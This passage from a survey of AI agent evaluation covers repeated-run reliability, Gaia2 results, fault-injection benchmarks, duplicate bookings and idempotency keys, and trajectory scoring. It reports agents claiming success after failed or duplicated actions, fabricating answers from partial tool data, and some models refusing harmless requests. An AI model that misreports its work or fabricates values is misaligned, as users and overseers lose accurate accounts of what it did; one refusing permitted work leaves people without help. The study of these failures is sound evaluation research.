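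Checking an agent's actions and checking the final state can give different results when the agent corrects its own mistake. If an agent creates a calendar event on the wrong day, deletes it and creates the right one, it has made more write actions than the annotator did, so it would apparently fail under Gaia2's rules, though it would pass a comparison of final calendars. Which result is better depends on whether the mistake affected anyone before the agent corrected it.

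### What one successful run leaves unknown

One correct booking shows that an agent can succeed, not that it usually will. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

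To estimate pass^k from *n* recorded runs of a task, *c* of them successful, evaluators calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If an agent succeeded in four runs out of five, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeeded in six of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

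An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has a pass^8 of 17%, the lowest possible for an agent with an 80% average. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the others has the same average, but its pass^8 is 80%. The second agent is easier to use because people can learn which tasks to give it. In 2024, GPT-4o was between these two extremes. It solved 61% of the shop tasks per attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. With a 61% chance on each task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

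Many papers instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The two names are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass@8 of more than 99.99%. This measure suits tasks such as programming, where a developer can discard the attempts that fail their tests. It is less suited to tasks such as issuing refunds, because a customer can't discard a wrong one.

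*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) reports pass@3 for a test modelled on tau-bench. The test's requests deliberately leave out details that the agent has to look up or ask about. Claude Opus 5 left the database in exactly the goal state at least once in three attempts on 46.67% of the tasks. Its pass^3, the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts, can't have been higher and was probably lower.

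Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied repeated runs more broadly. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA questions and on 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the rest because of known errors. Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, they set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. They then scored the consistency of the outcomes on each task as

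(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. (An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.)

Consistency was modest for all models, and current leading models had not reliably improved on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, which also covered robustness and how well agents judged their own success, rose slightly over the two years, much less than accuracy did. It improved moderately on tau-bench and very little on GAIA.

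Rabanser and colleagues also gave the agents five rewordings of each task with the same meaning. The rewordings affected some models' success much more than others'. After each run, they asked the agents to rate their confidence. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA their ratings were no better than older models' at separating right answers from wrong ones, and some of the newest models' ratings were worse. An agent that is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70% of them right has an accurate average confidence, but its ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check.

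After one correct GAIA answer, we still don't know whether the agent would get it right again, get it right if the user had worded the question differently, or recognise a wrong answer. This is because the agent was tested only once, not because the test scored a short answer. Rabanser and colleagues measured all three on GAIA itself, and a test that checks what the agent changed would also leave them unknown if it ran each task only once. Each task has to be repeated quite a few times, because even an agent that succeeds only 69% of the time has a 5% chance of eight successes in a row.

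A small difference in setup can change an agent's result. In AGIBenchmark, eleven runs accidentally happened twice because of a handover between rented machines. Zhu and colleagues report that the three pairs from a single machine were identical word for word. The other eight pairs ran under different graphics driver versions, and all of them differed, even though the model, task and random seed were the same. In five of the eight, the difference changed either the score or whether the agent got far enough to receive a correction that was part of the test.

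### Why GAIA's makers built Gaia2

Grégoire Mialon and Thomas Scialom worked on both GAIA and Gaia2. *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), the Hugging Face post that announced the new benchmark, describes GAIA's easiest levels as too easy for models and its hardest questions as nearly solved. (By June 2026, a system that combined several models had scored 93.36% on the *GAIA Leaderboard*.) GAIA was also read-only, and its makers wanted to test write actions.

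The live web is a poor place to test what an agent changes, because write actions make runs there even harder to reproduce, according to *ARE* (2025), the report on the software behind Gaia2. If an agent books the last free appointment, the next agent faces a different task. Testers can reset a simulated phone to the same state before every run.

The second change is that time passes in Gaia2 while the agent works. Friends reply and emails arrive whether or not the agent has finished, whereas the environments in tau-bench and SWE-bench pause while the model thinks. In one Gaia2 scenario, the agent must message the colleagues the user is meeting that day to ask who should order the cab, and order it itself if nobody answers within three minutes. An agent that takes five minutes to reach the right decision fails.

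Gaia2 has 800 original scenarios in five groups. In Search scenarios, the agent has to find information, such as the city where most of the user's friends live. Execution scenarios require long series of write actions, such as adding a year to the age of every contact who is 24 or younger. Ambiguity scenarios contain contradictory or impossible requests, which the agent should raise with the user. Adaptability scenarios change while the agent is working, and Time scenarios have deadlines. Another 320 scenarios repeat some of these with unreliable tools or with other agents in place of apps.

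### What search scores predicted in Gaia2

This design makes Gaia2's results a useful natural experiment. Comparisons between GAIA and tau-bench mix the effect of write actions with differences in apps, tools and scaffolds. In Gaia2, the Search group is much like an answer-scored tool benchmark, and the other groups use the same phone, the same tools and the same scaffold. Froger and colleagues tested 14 configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. These are the scores of six of them, in percent:

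| Configuration | Search | Execution | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 79.6 | 69.2 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.8 | 57.9 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7 | 39.2 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 |
| Grok-4 | 57.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 36.0 | 34.2 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 17.5 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

The paper doesn't report how closely the groups agree, but its full results table is enough to calculate rank correlations across all 14 configurations:

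| Group | Rank correlation with Search | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0.93 | 0.78 to 0.98 |
| Execution | 0.85 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| Adaptability | 0.80 | 0.46 to 0.93 |
| Time | 0.12 | −0.44 to 0.61 |

(The intervals use the same approximation as before, and are probably too narrow because GPT-5 appears three times and two other models twice.)

These correlations support choosing agents by short answers, since models that were better at finding information on the phone were mostly better at changing things on it too. Without Grok-4, the correlation between Search and Execution rises to 0.94. Hugging Face concluded in its announcement that search and instruction following are "not a good proxy" for more realistic tasks. That is right about the level of the scores, as GPT-5 (high) got 79.6% on Search but only 40.4% on Adaptability. But it is too pessimistic about how the models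 rank, except on Time.

Grok-4 is nevertheless a serious exception. The Search scores of Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet differed by only 2.3 points, well within the margin of error. On Execution, where tasks involve long series of changes, Grok-4 scored 8.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.2% and Claude 4 Sonnet 57.9%. A company choosing among them by Search score would have had no reason to avoid Grok-4, even for work like the Execution tasks. The correlation across all 14 configurations can still be high because Search scores, like exam scores, separate old models from new ones better than they separate close rivals.

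The pass rates don't show why Grok-4 did so badly. It may have planned its changes poorly, or it may have had trouble with the way this scaffold expects tool calls. Either way, a reader could not have predicted the poor result from its Search score.

Time is a different sort of exception, because its score depends partly on how quickly a company's servers run the model, which can improve without any change to the model itself. GPT-5 (high) had the best Search score but failed every Time scenario. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was thinking, GPT-5 passed 34.4% of them, overtaking Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of the scenarios, but had been too slow to do it in time.

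Whether this counts against short-answer tests depends on what the score is for. GPT-5's Search score was a better measure of what the model can work out than the zero was. But the zero is what matters to a user waiting for a cab, and a test without a time limit can't predict it. The correlation of 0.12 is also weak evidence for any general conclusion about deadlines, because nearly every configuration scored under 9% and many ranks depend on differences of less than a point.

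Two things limit how far this experiment supports short-answer benchmarks in general. Search scenarios require an agent to use the same apps as the write tasks, so the correlations would probably be lower for a closed-book exam. The models are also old. The newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* in June 2026 was from September 2025, and Gaia2's developers had expected scores to rise quickly.

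### Results from newer models and tests

Sierra, the company whose researchers built tau-bench, has since extended it with *τ³-Bench*, which corrects faulty tasks and adds difficulty through spoken conversations and large collections of internal documents. Ordinary text conversations have become much easier for models. *τ-Voice* reports that GPT-5 completes 85% of 278 tasks by text, while voice agents complete only 31% to 51%, even with clear audio. The voice agents run on different models, so the gap isn't due to speech alone. On τ-Banking, agents have to find the relevant rules in a bank's documents. In a post that discusses Claude Opus 4.7, a model from 2026, Sierra puts the room for improvement on this test at about 63 percentage points, which means that the best agent succeeds on about 37% of first attempts.

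Long tasks still separate models that look similar on short ones. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tracks agents through command-line tasks segment by segment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 74% (geometric means). Over six segments, these rates compound to success rates of 47% and 16%.

**Real websites.** *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests write actions on live websites. Its 153 tasks include buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs on 144 sites. For each task, a person first completed the form and identified the request that would submit it. When an agent sends that request, software records its contents and blocks it, so nobody receives a fake job application. The test thus examines the change the agent tried to make. It leaves out tasks in which steps before the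 final request have irreversible effects.

The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Every model failed on the same 68 tasks. These scores reflect more than the ability to fill in forms. Some sites blocked agents as bots, and some models refused harmless requests. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation page and then didn't submit. A user would count all of these as failures, but someone trying to find out what the model can do should separate them.

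The grading is also less reliable than in tau-bench, because a language model judges whether each run passed. Zhang and colleagues compared this judge's verdicts on two models with those of a human reviewer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge and the reviewer agreed on 93% of runs. For GPT-5.4, they agreed on 85%, but only on failures. The paper's percentages correspond to 10 passes from the judge, 13 from the reviewer and 23 disagreements, so the two cannot have passed any of the same runs. The judge's total for GPT-5.4 was about right, but its verdicts were useless for telling which tasks the model had completed.

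AGIBenchmark, whose unclear booking replies came up earlier, uses a separate program for each of its 24 tasks to score the final state. It also checks whether the agent broke a rule along the way and whether what the agent saw supports its report. Zhu and colleagues tested 15 fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. The two best completed 22 tasks under normal conditions, and three completed none.

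For one of those three models, 60 of 72 runs ended because it wrote a tool call in a format the software didn't recognise. The model broke no rules, because most of the rules forbid certain actions and it took very few actions. A low violation rate means little unless the agent also completes its tasks.

In a second condition, the agent started with outdated information and received an explicit correction the first time it used that information. The final task was the same as before, but 52 of the 129 earlier successes became failures, while 20 of the 231 earlier failures became successes. Each model had only one run per task and condition, so some of these changes are due to chance, but chance alone probably would not lower the total number of successes from 129 to 97.

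The unclear replies affected only the 12 tasks that require a write action:

| Condition | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Normal reply | 70 of 180 (39%) |
| Unclear reply, action had taken effect | 67 of 180 (37%) |
| Unclear reply, action had not taken effect | 14 of 180 (8%) |

This is close to what would happen if most agents assumed that their action had worked. The records of the runs also suggest that they did. Of the 310 runs in which the agent received an unclear reply, it successfully looked up the affected record first in 63 and successfully repeated the action first in 12. In the other 235 it did neither. The two best models, which had completed 11 of these 12 tasks under normal conditions, succeeded in only about half of their runs after an unclear reply.

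## Experiments that make tools fail

AGIBenchmark's unclear replies are an example of fault injection, deliberately making a tool fail or return wrong data to see how an agent responds. Most benchmarks use working tools, except in a few groups of tasks such as the Gaia2 scenarios with unreliable apps. If an agent attempts the same task with and without a fault, researchers can tell whether it can't do the task at all or can do it only when nothing goes wrong.

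### What recovery involves

To recover from a failure, an agent has to notice it, find out what state the failure left behind, and then retry, undo the damage, or stop and tell the user. The right choice depends on what went wrong. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gives three examples. If a data service is briefly unavailable, the agent can send the same request again. If a file editor rejects an edit because a required field is empty, the agent has to correct the request. If a service refuses access because the agent lacks permission, repeating the request won't help, and the agent should tell the user.

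A closed-book question can't test how a model handles a tool failure, because the model takes no action that could fail. A test maker could describe a failure and ask what to do next, but the description would reveal that something had gone wrong. During a task, the error is one message among many, and models often respond badly to it. In one experiment by Woo and colleagues, five of the six open models retried the failed call in at most 37% of cases after a temporary error.

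Recovery also depends on how the scaffold presents an error, so a recovery score describes a model in a particular scaffold. When software repeated the error in a new message with a sentence of advice, success on a benchmark's tasks with visible errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion.

### A booking that times out

If a booking goes through but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that resends the request can book twice, as in the earlier example of the meeting with Priya. The same could happen in the dental errand if two dentists are free on Tuesday at 10:00. If only one is free, the clinic's site will refuse the second request and the retry will do no harm.

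Checking the clinic's records before retrying prevents a duplicate if the first booking is already there, but not if the request is still being processed. Suppose the site is overloaded and takes 90 seconds to process the request. The agent stops waiting after 30 seconds, finds no appointment in the records and books again. The original request goes through a minute later, and the clinic ends up with two bookings.

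*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Suppose the first request never arrives in one case and arrives late in another. The agent can't tell the two cases apart until the late request takes effect. To always complete the task in the first case, the agent must resend the request within some time *T*. It will do the same in the second case, so if the delay is longer than *T*, there will be two bookings. Waiting before checking is safe only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

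The usual remedy, which only the clinic can add, is an idempotency key. The agent attaches this label to a request and reuses it when it retries. The server carries out at most one request with each label, so the clinic would make only one booking however late the first request arrived.

### UndoBench

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of lost confirmation. The main experiment used 12 workflows, including renewing a subscription, sending a wire transfer and changing a database's structure. Each trial was a pair of runs with the same random seed, one without a fault and one in which the action took effect but the confirmation never arrived. A run succeeded only if it reached the goal without duplicate or missing actions.

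For pair *i*, let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeded without the fault, and let *F*ᵢ be 1 if it succeeded with the fault. *N* is the number of pairs.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success without faults | Σ*C*ᵢ / *N* | 2,406 of 2,880 (83.5%) |
| Overall recovery | Σ*F*ᵢ / *N* | 1,124 of 2,880 (39.0%) |
| Recovery on tasks the agent could otherwise do | Σ*C*ᵢ*F*ᵢ / Σ*C*ᵢ | 1,124 of 2,406 (46.7%) |

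The last measure leaves out agents that would have failed anyway. So the agents could do most of these tasks, but when a confirmation went missing, they failed more than half of the ones they could otherwise do.

It is less clear that this measures the models' ability to recover. The models were small (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B), and the agents followed fixed recovery policies. One policy resent a failed request up to three times. Another also attached idempotency keys. The third kept a log of the agent's actions, but the log didn't show what had happened on the server, so this policy mostly resent requests too. The outcome of resending depended heavily on the server. On five workflows without protection against duplicates, simple resending duplicated the action in all 400 trials, but when an agent resent a database change, the database rejected the duplicate. The 46.7% therefore reflects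 the retry software and the servers at least as much as the models.

The effect of making repeated requests safe supports this reading. When requests carried keys, recovery on subscription renewals rose from 40% to 100%, because the payment server recognised the keys. Across all 12 workflows, recovery rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%, because only three of the servers recognised them. Sah and colleagues then made every server recognise keys and tested two stronger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures happened before the agent had called a tool.

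Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. With simple resending, the two stronger models recovered in 78% of the trials they could otherwise complete if the fault came before the action took effect, but in only 21% if it came afterwards. Four workflows could also fail halfway through a change. Resending never fixed these partial failures, with or without keys, and checking the state first worked in only one of the four workflows. In a software repository, for example, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt. Agents may therefore need to be able to repair the state as well as inspect it.

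### When the model decides whether to retry

Li's benchmark, LIMBO, leaves the decision to the model. It has six simulated services, such as billing, email and software deployment, and every instruction ends by asking the agent to do each action exactly once. The table shows five of the nine models:

| Model | Completed the task when the request had not gone through | Made a duplicate when a check would have shown what happened | Made a duplicate when the request was still on its way |
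|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 14% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 21% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 83% | 84% |

In the simple case of a lost confirmation, the six leading models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they almost always checked first. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When Li had the software resend failed requests automatically, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Automatic resending probably explains much of the difference from UndoBench, where Gemini 3.8 Flash duplicated actions in 66% of trials under the simple policy.

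Requests still on their way were much harder, as the proof would suggest, and the leading models made duplicates in 56% of these runs. Being able to look up a request's result could even lead to more duplicates. When the service offered no lookup, the models usually asked a simulated human operator, and they made duplicates in 13% of runs across several kinds of fault. When they could look up the result, they trusted what they saw and made duplicates in about 30% of runs.

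Offering idempotency keys on every service lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, since agents used them almost every time. When delays could last up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking was less effective than using keys. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task, so a grader reading only its final message would have missed most of the duplicates.

An agent can also avoid duplicating an action without knowing whether the action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software just after an action had taken effect. With keys but no later check of the target system, the software made no duplicates, but in all 100 known cases it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. Such software couldn't reliably answer a person who asked whether the appointment exists.

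### AgentFaultBench

Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, used a real installation of GitLab, a platform on which software teams store files and track problems as "issues". The agent has to read some files, look through the existing issues, create exactly one new issue, write a report, check the result and reply in a fixed three-field format. The prompt supplies the text of the issue and the report, so the agent only has to carry out the steps. The main study included runs without a fault and runs with one of five faults:

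- GitLab refuses to create issues for one second.
- GitLab refuses changes for five seconds.
- The verification tool reports success without having checked anything.
- GitLab rejects the first three changes with a temporary server error.
- GitLab withdraws permission after the agent has made a change, so the agent can't finish.

Gupta scored the final state separately from the required procedure. Of 1,879 runs with known outcomes, 318 left the right issue and report but failed the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid final reply, and 311 also lacked some of the required reads. Results for the three models show how much this matters. In these runs, the agents received only a neutral reminder when they tried to finish too early:

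| Model | Right final state | Right state, procedure and reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 34% |

A test that checked only the files would give these models equal scores. But most of the 318 runs are not failures to recover. Even without a fault, GPT-4.1 met the full requirements in only 17 of the 32 known runs with neutral reminders, though it reached the right state in all of them. The prompt had already supplied the text, so the model skipped reads it didn't need. The habit could still cause trouble elsewhere, since an agent that doesn't check existing issues will eventually create a duplicate.

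The study mainly tested whether advice helps agents recover. Advice lowered GPT-4o mini's full success rate by 8.3 points compared with the neutral reminder. In 20 cases, the agent succeeded with the neutral reminder but not with the advice, and in all of them the fault was one of the brief refusals. With the advice, the agent made no further tool calls and reported that it couldn't finish, although GitLab would have accepted the change seconds later. It may have given up because the advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked.

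In later experiments with a revised recovery policy, newer models completed the recoverable cases. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the right state in 84 of 96 runs, with or without advice, and the fault made success impossible in the other 12. GPT-6.1 Sol did equally well, except that one outcome was unknown in each of two conditions. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 67 runs with automatic recovery alone and in 82 with advice and extra information.

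### Is recovery a separate ability?

These perfect scores weaken the case for treating recovery as separate from general ability. If every model that is good at ordinary tasks also handles failures, a test of ordinary tasks is enough. But a test on which the best models all get perfect scores can't show whether they differ in recovery. The faults in AgentFaultBench may be too easy. The software around the models also helped them by waiting out rate limits and preventing duplicate changes, and Gupta didn't run the later experiments without it. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse in a separate experiment, where giving it advice led to 17 fewer successes, all during bursts of server errors.

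Li's results are better evidence that completing a task and avoiding duplicates are distinct abilities. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 both completed nearly every task when the request had not gone through. When the request had gone through and a check would have shown this, GPT-4.1 made a duplicate in 83% of runs and Opus in none. A task-completion score that ignores duplicates wouldn't show this difference between the models.

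However, the models that recovered best were also mostly the newest and most capable, so a hard exam might have ranked them in roughly the same order. Testing this directly would require giving the same models an exam, which none of these experiments did.

Recovery may also involve several separate abilities. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared three models that reason at length before acting with similar models that don't. The reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well. An overall recovery rate would have hidden both differences, though three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule about reasoning.

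The evidence so far suggests that leading models can usually handle a clear error that an immediate check or a retry can resolve. General ability may be a reasonable guide to how well an agent handles such errors, but it is a worse guide when the agent gets no sign that something has failed.

### Obstacles on websites

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 519 tasks on seven simulated consumer websites, once on the normal site and once with an obstacle. The obstacle might be a phishing email, a hidden button, a temporary server error, or a "Saved" message when the site had saved nothing. Each obstacle had to be one that a competent user could detect and get around.

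A program then compared the site's data with a list of required and forbidden changes. For instance, if the task was to mark five unread invoice emails as read, the agent had to mark those five and change no other messages.

The success rates of six agents that read pages as text fell by 18 to 28 points. The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. It failed about 42% of the tasks it had solved on the normal site, which lowered its success rate by about 30 points, while newly solved tasks raised it by only about 2.5 points. Random variation between runs therefore can't explain much of the drop. People who attempted 140 of the tasks did 10 points worse with the obstacle on their first try and 5.7 points worse on their second.

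Of the text-based agents' classified failures, 75% were what Yin and colleagues call belief failures, in which the agent ended its run as if the task were finished, but a required change was missing. The labels come from simple rules that would also count an agent that ended its run by admitting it had failed. But in about three-quarters of the belief failures across all the agents tested, the agent's last reasoning contained a word such as "saved" or "success", so the label is probably right in most cases.

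The text-based agents had failed in 54% to 85% of the runs they declared finished. Four of the six declared almost every run finished, so their figures are close to their overall failure rates, and their declarations gave users almost no information about whether a run had succeeded.

False success messages were a common cause of failure. They appeared in 504 of the text-based agents' runs, and 70% of those runs failed. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site, received a forged success response and stopped without rechecking the order, which would have revealed the problem.

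Three agents that saw only screenshots failed differently. More than half of their classified failures were problems with acting on the page, usually repeating the same action without making progress. Checking the result matters less for an agent that gets stuck before submitting the form.

### Loud and silent failures

A tool can fail loudly, by returning an error message, or silently, by returning something that looks normal but is wrong. Kraishan gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and injected one fault per run. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, but in only 58.8% of runs where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% may have been false alarms that happened to be right. Instructing two models to check every result didn't help.

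*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested five agents on 120 scenarios. Each agent passed between 77 and 105. On average, they passed 92% of the scenarios with failed tool calls, such as timeouts and error messages, and 92% of those with attacks, such as hidden instructions. They averaged only 48% on scenarios with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, and every agent did worst on this group.

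In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented this figure as current, and the other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Software that retried failed calls raised the weakest agent's result on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but it didn't fix outdated data, because there was no error to trigger a retry.

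**Fabrication.** Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, compared final answers with the truth in 2,100 runs with faults. They counted a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact as fabricated, and an admission that the data was unavailable as an honest failure:

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |
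| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |

This test is scored on answers, so short answers can reveal something about recovery from tool faults if the tester controls the tools and the fault affects the answer. But an ordinary answer key gives no credit for either kind of failure, so it would rate DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as nearly equal, although Haiku misled the user more than three times as often.

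Incomplete data caused the most fabrication. When a tool returned only part of what the agent had asked for, 38% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15% of runs did, and 78% ended in an honest failure. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent correctly added up the data it had, but the user still gets a wrong total.

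Kaynar and colleagues confirmed the effect of incomplete data by changing only what the tool returned at the point of failure. Agents fabricated values in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16% when it returned a clear refusal. Telling agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall, but not when the data was incomplete. An agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

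**Failures that agents notice can still be hard to fix.** When access was denied, Kaynar's agents noticed the problem but gave a correct answer in only 7% of runs. In Kraishan's experiment, the only fault that clearly reduced recovery was a missing tool, even though the models noticed it 91% of the time. Silent corruption made little difference to the final state, partly because an agent that reads a wrong value may repeat it to the user without changing the state.

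*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used mostly loud, permanent faults and still found severe damage. The average task score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. The paper also compared the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of one model. The larger version did not keep a greater share of its score, but the uncertainty was wide enough to hide a sizeable advantage for either. Neither version was consistently better without faults. They scored 8.4 and 8.1 in one set of runs, and their order was reversed in another. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether more capable models recover better.

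Some agents got good scores by not using the tools. In one run with faults switched on, the larger model did a series of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. It would also have passed if graded against an answer key, although the run provided no evidence about whether it could recover from tool faults.

### How far the results apply

All these faults are artificial, and most of the experiments inject exactly one per run. Iannillo and colleagues did the most to make theirs realistic. They classified 57,240 discussions of problems and proposed changes in public software projects that supply tools to agents, and matched their mix of faults to the failures they found. About 71% of those failures were explicit errors and 19% were wrong or invalid outputs. However, developers are more likely to report persistent failures, and silent failures are probably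 underreported because nobody notices them.

None of the experiments estimates how often agents encounter such faults in ordinary use. The success rate on UndoBench fell by 44.5 points when every run had a fault. If a lost confirmation affected one task in a hundred, the average success rate would fall by less than half a point. That could still matter for payments, and in long tasks small risks at each step add up, as the earlier calculation of repair showed.

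A large number of runs can also make results look more precise than they are. UndoBench's 2,880 pairs come from only 12 workflows, so its main experiment's estimate of the benefit of adding keys is imprecise (10.7 points, with an interval from 0 to 24). AgentFaultBench's main study has 1,944 planned runs, but they use nine versions of one GitLab workflow, in three closely related families. The harm from giving GPT-4o mini advice is statistically significant if the nine versions are treated as independent (*p* = 0.047 after correction), but not if only the three families are (*p* = 0.75).

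Agents' results vary even without faults, so a failure after a fault isn't always due to the fault. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63% of the time. After a timeout, 60% of runs matched a fault-free run. Without the fault-free comparison, the timeout would have appeared to cause a 40% failure rate, when it made no clear difference.

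Many of the worst results also come from small or older models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. The browser agents were stronger, but newer models have replaced them. Li's experiment is the best guide to recent models. GPT-6 Astra made no duplicates when an immediate check could show what had happened, but made them in a quarter of runs when the request was still in transit. When the network delivered a request twice without reporting an error, GPT-6 Astra made duplicates in 74% of runs, about the same as GPT-5.4 mini.

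## Studies of full run records

Trajectory-based evaluation scores the steps of a run, either together with its result or instead of it. It does this because the answer and the final state may not show what went wrong or when. Researchers know this in advance in a fault experiment, because they cause the fault, but not in an ordinary run.

### What evaluators record and score

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a run record into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, such as the task, the tools and any standing instructions. The execution consists of the model's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The outputs are the final submission and the grading, including the grader's rules and decision.

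An agent's inputs can be hard to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that runs the model each supply some of them. But without the full instructions, an evaluator can't tell whether an agent that takes an unexpected approach has broken a rule.

The evaluator also has to decide which steps to score and who scores them. In the dental errand, a program can easily check whether the agent opened the work calendar before booking, but not whether it described the free times fairly to the user. A person can judge that, but not for thousands of runs, so most of the studies here use an LLM judge and have people check some of its verdicts.

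How much checking a judge needs depends on what it is used for. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for runs in which a coding agent deleted a database. Such runs are rare and people can quickly dismiss false alarms, so the main concern is that the judge will miss a real case. An evaluator estimating how a behaviour affects success has to worry about false alarms as well as misses.

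### Two agents with the same answer

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for such records with agents that would score equally against an answer key because they return the same answer to the same task. The agents differ in how many needless steps they take, whether they make things up, and how they cope with an unusable tool.

Their method, TRACE, has a language model score each of these differences. It treats a step as a written thought, a choice of tool, an input to that tool and the tool's output. The last three go into an "evidence bank", a list of what the agent has found out so far. The scores work as follows:

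- **Efficiency** is |*E*<sub>min</sub>| / |*E*|, where *E* is all the evidence the agent collected and *E*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest part of it that is enough to derive the answer.
- **Hallucination** is the share of steps whose written thought the earlier evidence doesn't support.
- **Adaptivity** depends on what the agent does after a tool fails. It gets credit if it acknowledges the failure and tries a sensible alternative.

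Suppose two agents have to find a time for the new dental appointment without booking it. Agent A opens the calendar, opens the booking site and answers, "Tuesday at 10:00." Agent B opens the calendar, assumes without checking that the clinic is closed on Monday, reads the clinic's price list, opens the booking site, opens the calendar again and gives the same answer. Agent A's efficiency is 1. Agent B needed only two of its four pieces of evidence, so its efficiency is 0.5. One of its five steps (counting the answer) rests on an invented fact, so its hallucination score is 0.2. The invented fact didn't affect this answer because the clinic had no suitable time on Monday, but the same habit could produce a wrong answer next week.

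TRACE's scores suit questions better than tasks that change something, such as booking a clinic appointment. If the confirmation is lost, checking the clinic's records is the one step that prevents a double booking. TRACE could lower the agent's score for that check, because the final answer may not need the evidence it collects. The adaptivity score treats repeated use of a failed tool as a failure to adapt, although retrying is the right response to a brief outage. TRACE also counts a thought as a hallucination if it draws on the model's own knowledge, even when that knowledge is correct.

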